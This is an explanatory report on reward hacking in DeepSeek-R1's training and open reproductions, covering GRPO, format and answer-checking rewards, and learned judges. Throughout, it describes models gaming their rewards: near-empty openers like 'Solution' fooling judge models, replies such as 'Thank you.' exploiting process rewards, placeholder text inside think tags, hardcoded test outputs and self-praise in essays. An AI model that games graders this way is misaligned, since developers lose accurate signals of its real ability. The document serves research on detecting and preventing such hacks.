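# Reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1 and open reproductions of reasoning-model training

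## How open reasoning models are trained, and what counts as reward hacking

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it gives an answer. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known early example with public weights (the numbers that make up the network). DeepSeek built it largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the score is the main guide, training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that nobody wanted. This failure is usually called reward hacking.

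DeepSeek trained two models. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model, a network trained only to predict text, with no instruction tuning. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate, but its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1*. Many groups then repeated this R1-Zero-type training in public, and most of what outsiders know about how it goes wrong comes from their papers, logs and failed runs.

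### One training step of R1-Zero

The step begins with a question placed in a short template, which describes a conversation where an assistant first thinks and then answers. The reasoning goes inside think tags and the answer inside a separate pair, but the template gives no advice on how to reason. Guo and colleagues limited it to layout so that they could observe what developed without steering the content.

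The model writes 16 responses to the same question. The responses differ because sampling is random, and on a moderately difficult question only some are correct. Each response can be up to 32,768 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). DeepSeek doubled this limit late in the run.

Next, a rule-based reward, meaning a fixed program, scores every response. The score has two parts with equal weight:

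$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward for a mathematics problem is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward is given for following the template's layout. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the same two-part reward on a trillion-parameter model and also scored the format as 0 or 1, so a response's total reward is 0, 1 or 2. A wrong answer with correct tags therefore gets the same reward as a right answer with incorrect tags, provided the program can still find the answer.

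DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each response with the rest of its group. The advantage of response *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward from a partial response. That network is usually about as large as the model itself. Its task is also awkward for long reasoning, since the model may later retract what it has written so far. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's average.

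Suppose all 16 responses follow the layout and 4 are correct. The correct responses score 2 and the other 12 score 1, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (2 − 1.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (1 − 1.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The point for format doesn't affect these advantages, because every response earned it and only differences within the group count. The scale of the scores doesn't affect them either. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores right and wrong answers as +1 and −1, which would give this group the same two advantages.

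The formula gives rare outcomes a large weight. If only one of the 16 responses is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. A reward hack that appears once, on a question the model otherwise fails, is therefore reinforced as strongly as a group of 16 allows.

If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* discards questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong and samples others in their place. Under the two-part reward, though, a question can still train the model when all 16 answers are wrong, but only on layout. If ten of those answers have the right layout, they each get an advantage of +0.77 and the other six get −1.29.

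Last comes the update. Every token in a response carries the advantage of the whole response, so the algorithm raises the probability of all the tokens in a correct response, false starts included, and lowers the probability of all the tokens in a wrong one, sound steps included. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The clip removes the incentive to move that ratio far in a single round. *DAPO* calculates that with the common setting of ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, which lets a token become eleven times as likely. The objective also includes a KL penalty, with a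 weight of 0.001, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. GRPO also averages these terms over a response in a way that introduces a length bias, explained in the section on response length.

One such update used 32 questions, or 512 responses, and R1-Zero went through 10,400 of them.

### Problems with checkable answers

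The procedure needs problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, gives two simple examples. One problem is to find the sum of all primes below 20, and the program extracts the number from the model's final boxed answer and compares it with 77. The other is to write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, and the program runs the code and checks that inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55.

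DeepSeek's training set had 26,000 mathematics questions with a number, expression or equation as the answer, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes with tests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. A proof in ordinary prose has no final value to match, many different proofs of one theorem may be valid, and a single bad step can sink a text that otherwise looks right. (Formal proofs are another matter, since a proof checker can verify every line, and *DAPO* counts automated theorem proving among the fields where rule-based rewards have worked.)

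Deciding which problems count as checkable is partly a matter of judgement. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, excluded proofs too, but they also excluded multiple-choice questions, which DeepSeek kept. One argument for excluding them is that a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a matching letter is weak evidence of good reasoning. *DAPO* went further and used a language model to rewrite its mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, a question whose answer has the form (a + √b)/c becomes a question about a + b + c. This removes most of the ways in which a parser can misread a correct answer.

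### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its responses were unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also weak outside reasoning tasks. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages. The scores below, from Guo and colleagues, are percentages. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to ordinary requests.

| Model | Training that produced it | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
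|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning of the base model on thousands of rewritten reasoning traces | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards and a language-consistency reward | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning of the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with rules for reasoning tasks and learned reward models for general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 |

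The rewritten traces came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept its correct and readable responses, human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational first-person style, and a language model rewrote more in the same style. Performance in mathematics fell at first, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of this set. To build the larger fine-tuning set, DeepSeek took the model from the end of its first round of reinforcement learning, sampled several responses per problem, and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions and other tasks.

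In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek added learned reward models, which are neural networks that score responses, for tasks where no fixed rule could judge the result. It didn't use them for reasoning tasks because it found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large runs, a choice the next section examines. Even for general requests, it used them only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. A claim about reward hacking "in R1" therefore needs to specify the training stage, because R1-Zero's training had no learned reward model to exploit, while the final stage of R1 did.

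### Hacks, side effects, artifacts and bugs

Guo and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when a model "exploits flaws or biases in the reward function" and scores highly without meeting the human intent behind it. This report similarly defines it as behaviour that raises the model's measured reward without serving the purpose of that reward. The behaviour need not be intentional. If one of the four correct responses in the worked example had reached the right answer by cheating, GRPO would have given it the same advantage of +1.73 as the three that did not cheat.

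Suppose a model given Lambert's Fibonacci exercise writes a function that returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for everything else. The function passes all three tests and earns a reward of 1. The reward was meant to encourage working code, but this code fails on input 2.

A side effect is behaviour that drifts because the reward doesn't depend on it. In a mathematics run, for example, the reasoning might gradually shrink to a private shorthand without verbs while the boxed answers stay as good as before. The program checks only the boxed answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning in ordinary prose. The shorthand may be inconvenient for a human reader, but it isn't a hack because it earns no extra reward. The standard real example is a reasoning trace that mixes languages.

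A training artifact comes from a part of the training setup other than the reward, such as the loss formula or the length limit. For example, if a run cuts every response at 1,000 tokens but many of its problems need 1,500, careful attempts at those problems end before they reach an answer and score 0, while quick guesses occasionally score 1. Over time, the responses get shorter and worse, even though the reward for a correct answer has no flaw.

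An artifact is a bug when the code does not do what its writers intended. For example, an off-by-one error in the data loader might pair every response with the reference answer to the next question. The rewards would then be close to noise, and the model might stagnate or degenerate without exploiting anything.

These categories are not always distinct, and bugs and hacks overlap the most. If a faulty answer matcher accepts any response that contains the right number somewhere, and the model learns to list fifty numbers, the flaw is a bug and the behaviour is a hack. The later sections count such cases as hacks, since the model increased its reward through behaviour the reward was not meant to encourage. In practice, the most useful test is to ask what would make the behaviour stop. A hack should fade once it no longer increases the reward. A side effect will persist until someone adds a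 reward or a filter for the neglected quality, an artifact until someone changes the loss or the limit, and a bug until someone repairs the code.

A single symptom can have any of these causes. Responses that keep getting longer may reflect better reasoning, padding that earns reward, a loss formula that favours length, or a software fault that prevents the model from stopping. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, warn that added length is sometimes only meaningless repetition. Identifying the cause requires examining the responses themselves, not just their average length, and preferably comparing a second run with one thing changed.

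### The open reproductions

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, and its first report didn't fully describe the training. When the *DAPO* team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with plain GRPO, the model scored 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model, and the team suspected that the R1 paper had omitted critical details. After several changes to the algorithm, the team's own system reached 50%.

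An open reproduction, as the term is used here, is a public attempt to repeat or improve on DeepSeek's training that releases code, data, logs, checkpoints (saved copies of the model) or a detailed report. Seven of them recur in what follows:

- *TinyZero* trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on multiplication and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to hit a target, for under $30. Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* identifies the team as a Berkeley group under the doctoral student Jiayi Pan. The group published its code and, unusually, its full experiment log.
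- SimpleRL began with a post by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) on 25 January 2025, with training code, about a 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 mathematics problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* extended the work to ten base models of different families and sizes. The project's repository, *simpleRL reason* (2025), records the release of all ten trained models and the code that March.
- Hugging Face's *Open R1* set out to rebuild the whole pipeline in three steps. Its news page marks only the first as complete, which is the training of small models on R1's outputs. It released training scripts, including one for GRPO, a set of 350,000 verified reasoning traces and a 7-billion-parameter model.
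- Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Hu and colleagues, comes with code, parameter settings, training data and weights in several sizes.
- *DAPO* has public training code and a set of 17,000 problems with integer answers.
- Olmo 3 Think (November 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, has checkpoints and data for every stage of training. Lambert calls it the most comprehensive open documentation of a reasoning model's full training.
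- *Ring-Zero* (July 2026) is the largest of these runs, at a trillion parameters. What Tang and colleagues share is a detailed report with settings, reward design and several comparison runs that failed.

How much outsiders can check depends on what developers release. Final weights show how the trained model behaves but little about how it came to behave that way. Outsiders can use a training log to see when reward and response length diverge. If they also have the code and data, they can rerun the training with a different reward and see whether the behaviour returns.

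These projects all differ from DeepSeek's run in ways that affect which hacks are possible. Hu and colleagues trained Open-Reasoner-Zero with PPO instead of GRPO, with no KL penalty and a reward for correctness only. Zeng and colleagues kept GRPO but also dropped the format reward. *Ring-Zero* kept both the correctness and format rewards, but replaced its answer matcher with a language model as judge once the problems became too hard for fixed rules. A model can't earn format points for an empty layout when there is no format reward, so the absence of that hack from Open-Reasoner-Zero doesn't show how common it would be under DeepSeek's reward.

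## Choosing the source of reward: fixed rules or a learned model

Developers planning a run like R1-Zero's must choose whether a fixed program or a learned model will compute the reward. A fixed program applies the same rule throughout training. A learned reward model, trained on judged examples, can also grade an essay or an unfinished argument. But its scores are predictions, which are most reliable on text that resembles its training examples.

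Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards text that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model overrates an odd phrase that the language model writes only once in 100,000 responses. A person testing the reward model by hand would probably never see it. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million responses, so the phrase would have come up about 50 times by chance alone, and each time the algorithm would have made it more likely.

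### DeepSeek's reasons

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gives three reasons for not using learned reward models to train R1-Zero: they "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning, retraining them takes extra computing resources, and they complicate the training pipeline.

Once the language model starts exploiting a flaw in the reward model, the developers have to collect and label examples, then train a new reward model, which will have flaws of its own. An answer matcher doesn't need this retraining. DeepSeek's training system also has to load a learned reward model onto the GPUs and run it over every response. The rule-checking programs need no GPU memory, and DeepSeek runs them alongside other work so that they don't delay training.

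The January paper's section on failed attempts covers process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek uses stronger wording here, writing that such a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", but the section includes no graph or example of a hacked response. DeepSeek adds that a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, that automatic labelling of steps may be inaccurate, and that human labelling doesn't scale. It found process reward models useful for picking the best of several finished responses, but in large-scale training it judged the benefit small compared with the extra computation. It also cautions that its own failures don't prove the approach unworkable.

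### The evidence in the later version

The later version of the paper keeps that passage and adds a supplementary section on reward hacking. Its one graph shows training with the helpfulness reward model, which DeepSeek built from ranked responses to general requests such as creative writing and factual questions. As training proceeds, the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, falls. DeepSeek attributes this to the model learning to write responses that the reward model overrates. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, a limit that the first version doesn't mention.

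This short exposure did not visibly harm programming performance. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, the finished R1 solved 83.5% of the medium problems and 34.4% of the hard ones, up from 81.4% and 33.2% before the final stage.

The graph is weaker evidence of hacking than it may seem, because the helpfulness model doesn't score Codeforces problems. The decline could also be a side effect of training on general requests, since the reward for those requests doesn't measure programming skill. Human ratings of the general replies would help separate the two explanations. If people found the high-scoring replies no better than earlier ones, the model was exploiting the reward. The supplementary section reports no such ratings.

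More importantly, DeepSeek published no comparable curve for mathematics or programming tasks scored by a learned reward model. It rejected learned rewards for those tasks, so its justification for R1-Zero's design relies on its own account of its experience. Other groups have since run versions of the missing experiment.

### Rewards for each step of the reasoning

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model and used it as the reward in mathematics training runs. They built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, and PRM800K, a public dataset of human judgements on individual reasoning steps. The reward model had the best average score reported up to then on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution.

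The team trained three Qwen base models on about 8,000 problems from the SimpleRL project, with eight responses per problem. Some runs used only rule-based rewards and others only the process reward model. A mixed version used the process reward model on every problem, plus a rule-based reward on the 800 problems whose reference answers the team kept.

A process reward model gives a list of scores, one per step, and the training algorithm has to combine them. The standard method in reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the scores from that point on (often with a discount for later steps, omitted here). Cheng and colleagues proposed the minimum instead:

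$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n \qquad\qquad G_t^{\text{min}} = \min(r_t, \dots, r_n)$$

In the minimum version, any step after the worst one gets zero credit. Suppose a response has ten planning steps that score +0.5 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −1. Its rewards sum to 4, while a correct solution with three steps at +0.6 each gets only 1.8, so the sum favours the wrong response. The minimum gives them −1 and +0.6, which ranks the correct solution higher. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also notes that a few high-scoring steps can make up for incorrect ones when rewards are summed.

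With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The model learned to write the plan that opens a solution and leave out the solution itself. By step 80, its average over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. The mixed version collapsed at the same point, so including a few checked answers did not prevent the collapse caused by summing the scores.

With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The runs that used the process reward model needed about 30% as many steps as the rules-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. At step 270, however, the share of correct answers dropped sharply in the run without reference answers, while the process reward kept rising. Accuracy fell because the model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all.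 The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point. A polite remark contains no mathematical error, and the reward model cannot detect that no solution follows.

DeepSeek's paper doesn't include a curve like this one, which shows a learned reward on reasoning tasks rising as correctness falls. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that relied on the process reward model alone, and they too call hacking inevitable in that setting. Their runs were smaller than DeepSeek's, with models of at most about 7 billion parameters, and the failure appeared within a few hundred steps.

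The mixed version with the minimum stayed stable. Its best checkpoint averaged 53.3% on the five benchmarks from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 48.3% for rules alone and 49.3% for the process reward model alone. But 4.5 of the 5 points between the mixed version and rules alone come from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems. The gains on the other two base models were smaller but more evenly spread. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the collapse at step 270 doesn't lower the 49.3% for the process reward model alone. A developer with no checked answers would have had trouble knowing which checkpoint to keep.

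Cheng and colleagues also describe one failure as reward hacking that fits better under training artifacts. One version of their algorithm subtracted an average score from a response's total once for every step. If the average is 0.1 and two responses both total 0.6, the one with two steps ends up with 0.4 and the one with five steps with 0.1. The model learned to write its whole response as one step. The problem came from the formula rather than the reward model's scores, and changing the formula removed it.

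Rules failed in one of these experiments as well. When the team doubled the weight of the process rewards, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that the answer checker still marked correct. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such responses. The team gave a reward of 0 to correct responses that its repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

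### Judges that see the reference answer

Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than grading reasoning steps, and a language model can do it even when they are worded differently. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists these language-model judges, along with fixed rules, as robust protection against reward hacking. It adds that the judges work best for short, well-defined answers and less well for open-ended writing.

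*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed, with the model getting rewards for responses that didn't answer the question. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the response, and replied yes or no for a reward of 1 or 0. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The judge consistently accepted them as correct.

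The team then tested ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, a full stop and a colon, on several judges using five sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of these responses that each judge wrongly accepted on one set, which covers many school and university subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
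| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

These rates explain the collapse. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" on 69% of the questions. If the model being trained succeeds less often than that when it tries to answer properly, the one-word response gets a higher average reward, and reinforcement learning will favour it.

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge did far worse than its 7-billion-parameter relative, so size offered no protection. Special training did not always help either. General-Verifier, a model built to judge answers, accepted a blank space as correct on 66.8% of the questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made matters worse. Removing the question from the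 judge's prompt helped substantially. One plausible explanation is that a judge given the question partly solves it and then compares its own solution with the reference, largely ignoring the response.

Zhao and colleagues repaired this weakness with little effort. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to the 160,000 examples in an existing judge's training set. The two judges they trained on this larger set accepted at most 0.2% of the near-empty responses on the questions in the table. On a separate set of open-domain questions, the larger judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time. The smaller judge agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses, so it had not become stricter about everything. However, these tests used a fixed list of phrases, and a model in training would try others. The original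 weakness came to light only because of a training run.

DeepSeek's favourable view of such judges may partly reflect how it used them. To build R1's fine-tuning data, it used its DeepSeek-V3 model to compare responses with reference answers and kept the ones that passed. A mistake in this filtering adds a bad example to the dataset but does not compound. When the same judge supplies the reward, the next update makes a wrongly rewarded response more common, so the judge then has to score more responses like it.

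### Essays and everyday requests

An essay has no reference answer to match. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied R1-Zero's method to creative writing, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B base model, and compared two learned rewards. The first was an ordinary reward model that gives each response a single number, which the team trained on about 200,000 human preferences and used with GRPO. The second was a judge that reads two responses, writes criteria and a critique, then scores each response from 0 to 10. For this judge, the team changed the algorithm to pick one response from the group at random as a temporary reference and give every other response +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not.

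| | Single-number reward model | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human preferences, creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Agreement with human preferences, everyday writing | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Trained model's score on WritingBench, a public test | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Trained model's score on the team's own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Mean response length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Mean length of self-explanation | 417 | 58 |

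The last row shows how much of the average response the model spent explaining or praising its own work, for example by telling the user how well the poem meets the request. This share was 22% with the single-number reward and 4% with the pairwise judge. The single-number run also produced early responses that were largely unreadable, yet its model scored higher on WritingBench than the one trained with the pairwise judge. Jia and colleagues conclude that a model can game WritingBench too, since the benchmark relies on a learned judge.

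The first two rows are the most useful for choosing a reward model. The single-number model matched human judgments more often but gave the worse training result. Agreement on a fixed set of examples measures how a reward model handles responses that people have written or collected, while training depends on how it handles the responses a model produces to earn a high reward.

The team changed the reward model and the algorithm together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The team's own test also uses a learned scorer, although its scores tracked human judgements closely. Human graders compared only a second pair of models, which the team had fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. In 166 comparisons, they preferred the model trained with the pairwise judge 28 times and the other model 18 times, and rated the two equal 120 times. The choice of reward seems to have mattered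 much less when training started from a fine-tuned model.

Models that judge answers to general requests also favor longer ones. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by a Tencent team separate from the SimpleRL team, trained Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on a mixture of tasks. About 304,000 prompts in mathematics and science had reference answers. Another 36,000 came from real conversations, and a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B scored those responses from −5 to 5. When the team trained on the conversations alone, the model mostly answered with little or no real reasoning. During training, answers to general requests also kept getting longer without more substantial thinking behind them.

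To counter this, the team added a length penalty that applies only to general requests. It has two parts, which are added together and then doubled. The first starts when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the thinking that precedes it, and reaches −1 when the gap is 2,048 tokens. The second applies to any answer longer than 1,024 tokens and can also reach −1.

A 3,000-token answer with 500 tokens of thinking gets a penalty of 2 × (−1 − 0.75) = −3.5. If the model writes 2,500 tokens of thinking before the same answer, the penalty shrinks to 2 × (0 − 0.75) = −1.5. The extra thinking raises the reward by two points, while the reward model's own scores span ten. Zeng and colleagues at Tencent report that response length grew more steadily with this penalty, as intended. But the formula depends only on token counts, so a model could earn those two points by padding its reasoning instead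 of its answer.

### What fixed rules miss

One argument for learned judges is that fixed rules make mistakes. If the reference answer is √2/2, a simple matcher will reject 1/√2, although the two are equal. Algebra software can catch many such cases, and DeepSeek used the program SymPy to compare expressions when it selected training examples. Answers in words, lists in a different order and numbers with units are still hard to match. A faulty answer parser in Hugging Face's Open R1 project, described in the section on reading training logs, shows how much can depend on this small piece of code.

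GRPO can train a model away from a correct solution if the matcher wrongly rejects its answer. In the earlier example, 4 of 16 responses were correct and each had an advantage of +1.73. If the matcher fails to recognise one of the four, its advantage falls to −0.48, and the algorithm makes every sound step in that response less likely. On a hard problem with a single correct response, the same mistake gives all 16 equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the correct one.

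Still, a model gains nothing when a matcher rejects a correct answer, so training mainly pushes it to write answers in the form the matcher accepts, which is usually harmless. But the model can raise its reward by producing more wrong answers that are accepted. A judge with a lower overall error rate than a matcher can therefore be the worse source of reward, if its few errors include accepting a phrase like "Solution" as the answer to most questions.

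The greater drawback of fixed rules is that they exclude some problems, such as proofs. This matters more as models improve, since many of the hardest problems don't end in a number. *Ring-Zero* switched to a language model as judge when its problems became too hard for fixed rules to grade.

After the switch to a learned judge, the model being trained gains the most from fooling it on the hardest problems, because honest attempts succeed least often there. GRPO adds to this gain by giving extra weight to rare successes.

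Since R1, researchers at DeepSeek have kept trying to make learned rewards more reliable. In April 2025 a group that included several R1 authors published Self-Principled Critique Tuning, which trains a reward model to write grading criteria for each request, and a critique based on them, before it gives a score. Jia and colleagues adapted this method for their pairwise judge. DeepSeek's objection to learned rewards in R1-Zero was thus a judgement about one kind of task.

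### Which reward for which task

For problems with short, definite answers, the evidence favours fixed rules. They take little compute, and outsiders can read the program to see exactly what it accepts. The open runs also support DeepSeek's warning about learned rewards for reasoning problems, where process reward models and reference-based judges both failed in much smaller runs than R1-Zero. DeepSeek's claim that such rewards "inevitably" lead to hacking holds best for a learned reward used alone, since checked answers for only a tenth of the problems kept one of Cheng and colleagues' runs stable.

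Learned rewards are the practical choice for essays, conversation, and mathematics problems whose answers a program can't compare. They can also speed up learning where checkable answers are scarce or expensive. To limit reward hacking, developers can restrict how long they train with a learned reward, as DeepSeek did by using one for only 400 steps. They can also mix in problems with checked answers, so that the model is still rewarded for solving them. Before training begins, they should test the reward model on near-empty and self-praising responses, although a reward model that passes may still be exploitable.

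The most valuable precaution is to track a measure of quality that isn't used in training. Cheng and colleagues could see the failure at step 270 because they logged the share of correct answers even in runs where the reward didn't depend on it. For essays, the nearest equivalent is to have people regularly read a sample of responses, since a second learned scorer may share the first one's weaknesses.

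## Writing a format reward

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning inside think tags, whatever the reasoning contained. DeepSeek did this to make the reasoning easier to interpret and analyse, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The tags also let an application hide the reasoning and show the user only the answer.

DeepSeek set another layout rule for mathematics, which required the final answer to appear in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that the answer matcher could find it. Other groups use the word "format" for both kinds of rule, which accounts for some of their disagreement about whether format rewards help.

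### How the check works

A format check is usually a regular expression, a pattern that a program compares with the response. TRL, Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning on language models, includes one. In an example from the *TRL documentation*, a response with its reasoning between the two think tags scores 1.0, and the same response without the closing tag scores 0.0. Mintlify's copy of the documentation shows the pattern, which requires a response to begin with the opening tag, contain no second opening tag, and contain a closing tag. Any text can follow the closing tag.

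The function also accepts any text between the tags, or no text at all. Hugging Face's tests for it include an empty think block as a layout that should pass. That is reasonable for a function that only checks tags, but it means a model can earn the full format reward without reasoning.

Other patterns are stricter. An example in Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview* requires a line break after the opening think tag, an answer block that starts on the line after the closing think tag, a line break inside that block, and nothing after the block. A response that starts its reasoning on the same line as the opening think tag can score 1 under TRL's pattern but always scores 0 under this one.

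### Why layout can take over

When all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, GRPO can still train the model on format. If 8 of the responses have correct tags, those score 1 and the others score 0, which gives advantages of +1 and −1.

An obvious precaution is to make the format reward small. PyTorch's TorchRL library does this for Countdown, the number game that *TinyZero* used: 1.0 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a wrong expression in a valid answer tag, and 0 otherwise. But in the group of 16 wrong answers, scores of 0.1 and 0 have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. If *w* is the weight of the format reward and *p* the share of responses with correct tags, a tagged response in an all-wrong group gets

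$$A_{\text{tagged}} = \frac{w - pw}{w\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The format reward's weight cancels out because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which shrinks along with the reward. The same happens in a group where every answer is right.

The weight matters only when correctness varies too. In the next example, 4 of the 16 answers are right, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones have correct tags. The matcher can read an answer without tags. The table shows the advantages for three format weights.

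| Response | Number | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, correct tags | 2 | +1.89 | +2.00 | +1.84 |
| Right answer, no tags | 2 | +0.38 | +1.00 | +1.61 |
| Wrong answer, correct tags | 6 | +0.38 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Wrong answer, no tags | 6 | −1.13 | −1.00 | −0.69 |

When the format and accuracy rewards have equal weight, GRPO reinforces a wrong answer with tags as much as a right answer without them. With a format weight of 0.5, GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages the tagged wrong answer, and with a weight of 0.1, it makes that answer less likely.

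Early in training, a base model fails many questions completely, so the format reward provides much of the signal, whatever its weight. This is often harmless, and even useful, because the format reward stops affecting any advantage once all 16 responses have correct tags. It becomes dangerous when the easiest way to get the layout right is to give up on the question. On a problem the model can't solve, a response with correct tags and nothing inside them gets +1 in the first example, while a careful attempt that hits the length limit before the closing tag gets −1.

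Two changes to the algorithm would limit this effect. *DAPO* filters out questions whose groups vary only in layout, and a variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, a format weight of 0.1 produces advantages of only ±0.05 in the all-wrong group.

### Tags without reasoning

Developers want the tags because they want reasoning inside them, but a pattern match only tests for the tags. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, published the best-known list of ways in which a model can satisfy one and not the other. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is which. With their early reward rules, they consistently saw the model do the following:

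- skip the think block and answer directly;
- put the reasoning inside the answer tags;
- guess repeatedly without proper reasoning;
- add irrelevant nonsense to the answer;
- give a correct answer in a form the program could not extract;
- return to thinking after it had already given an answer;
- repeat the question, or write a phrase such as "thinking process here", in place of reasoning.

The last item is the clearest hack. The prompt showed the required layout with the words "reasoning process here" between the think tags, so the model could fill the block with text very close to the placeholder. Guessing can also earn reward, since a puzzle with three characters has only eight possible answers. A correct answer that the program can't extract gets less reward than it should, so that item is a formatting failure, not a hack.

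Xie and colleagues tightened the rules several times. Each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the conclusion had to be extractable, and the think block had to contain genuine reasoning. A correct layout scored +1 and an incorrect one −1. The program compared the answer with the solution only if the layout was correct. It gave +2 for a full match, −1.5 for a mismatch, and −2 if it found no readable answer. With a correct layout, a right answer therefore totaled 3 and a wrong one −0.5.

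They call the result "nearly unhackable". That description fits the tag rules better than the demand for genuine reasoning, which matching tags cannot enforce. *SAIL-RL* (2025), a training method for models that also handle images, uses language-model judges to grade the reasoning on its logic, its factual grounding and whether it justifies the answer. The average grade becomes part of the reward. This method evaluates the content of the think block, but it also brings back the weaknesses of learned rewards.

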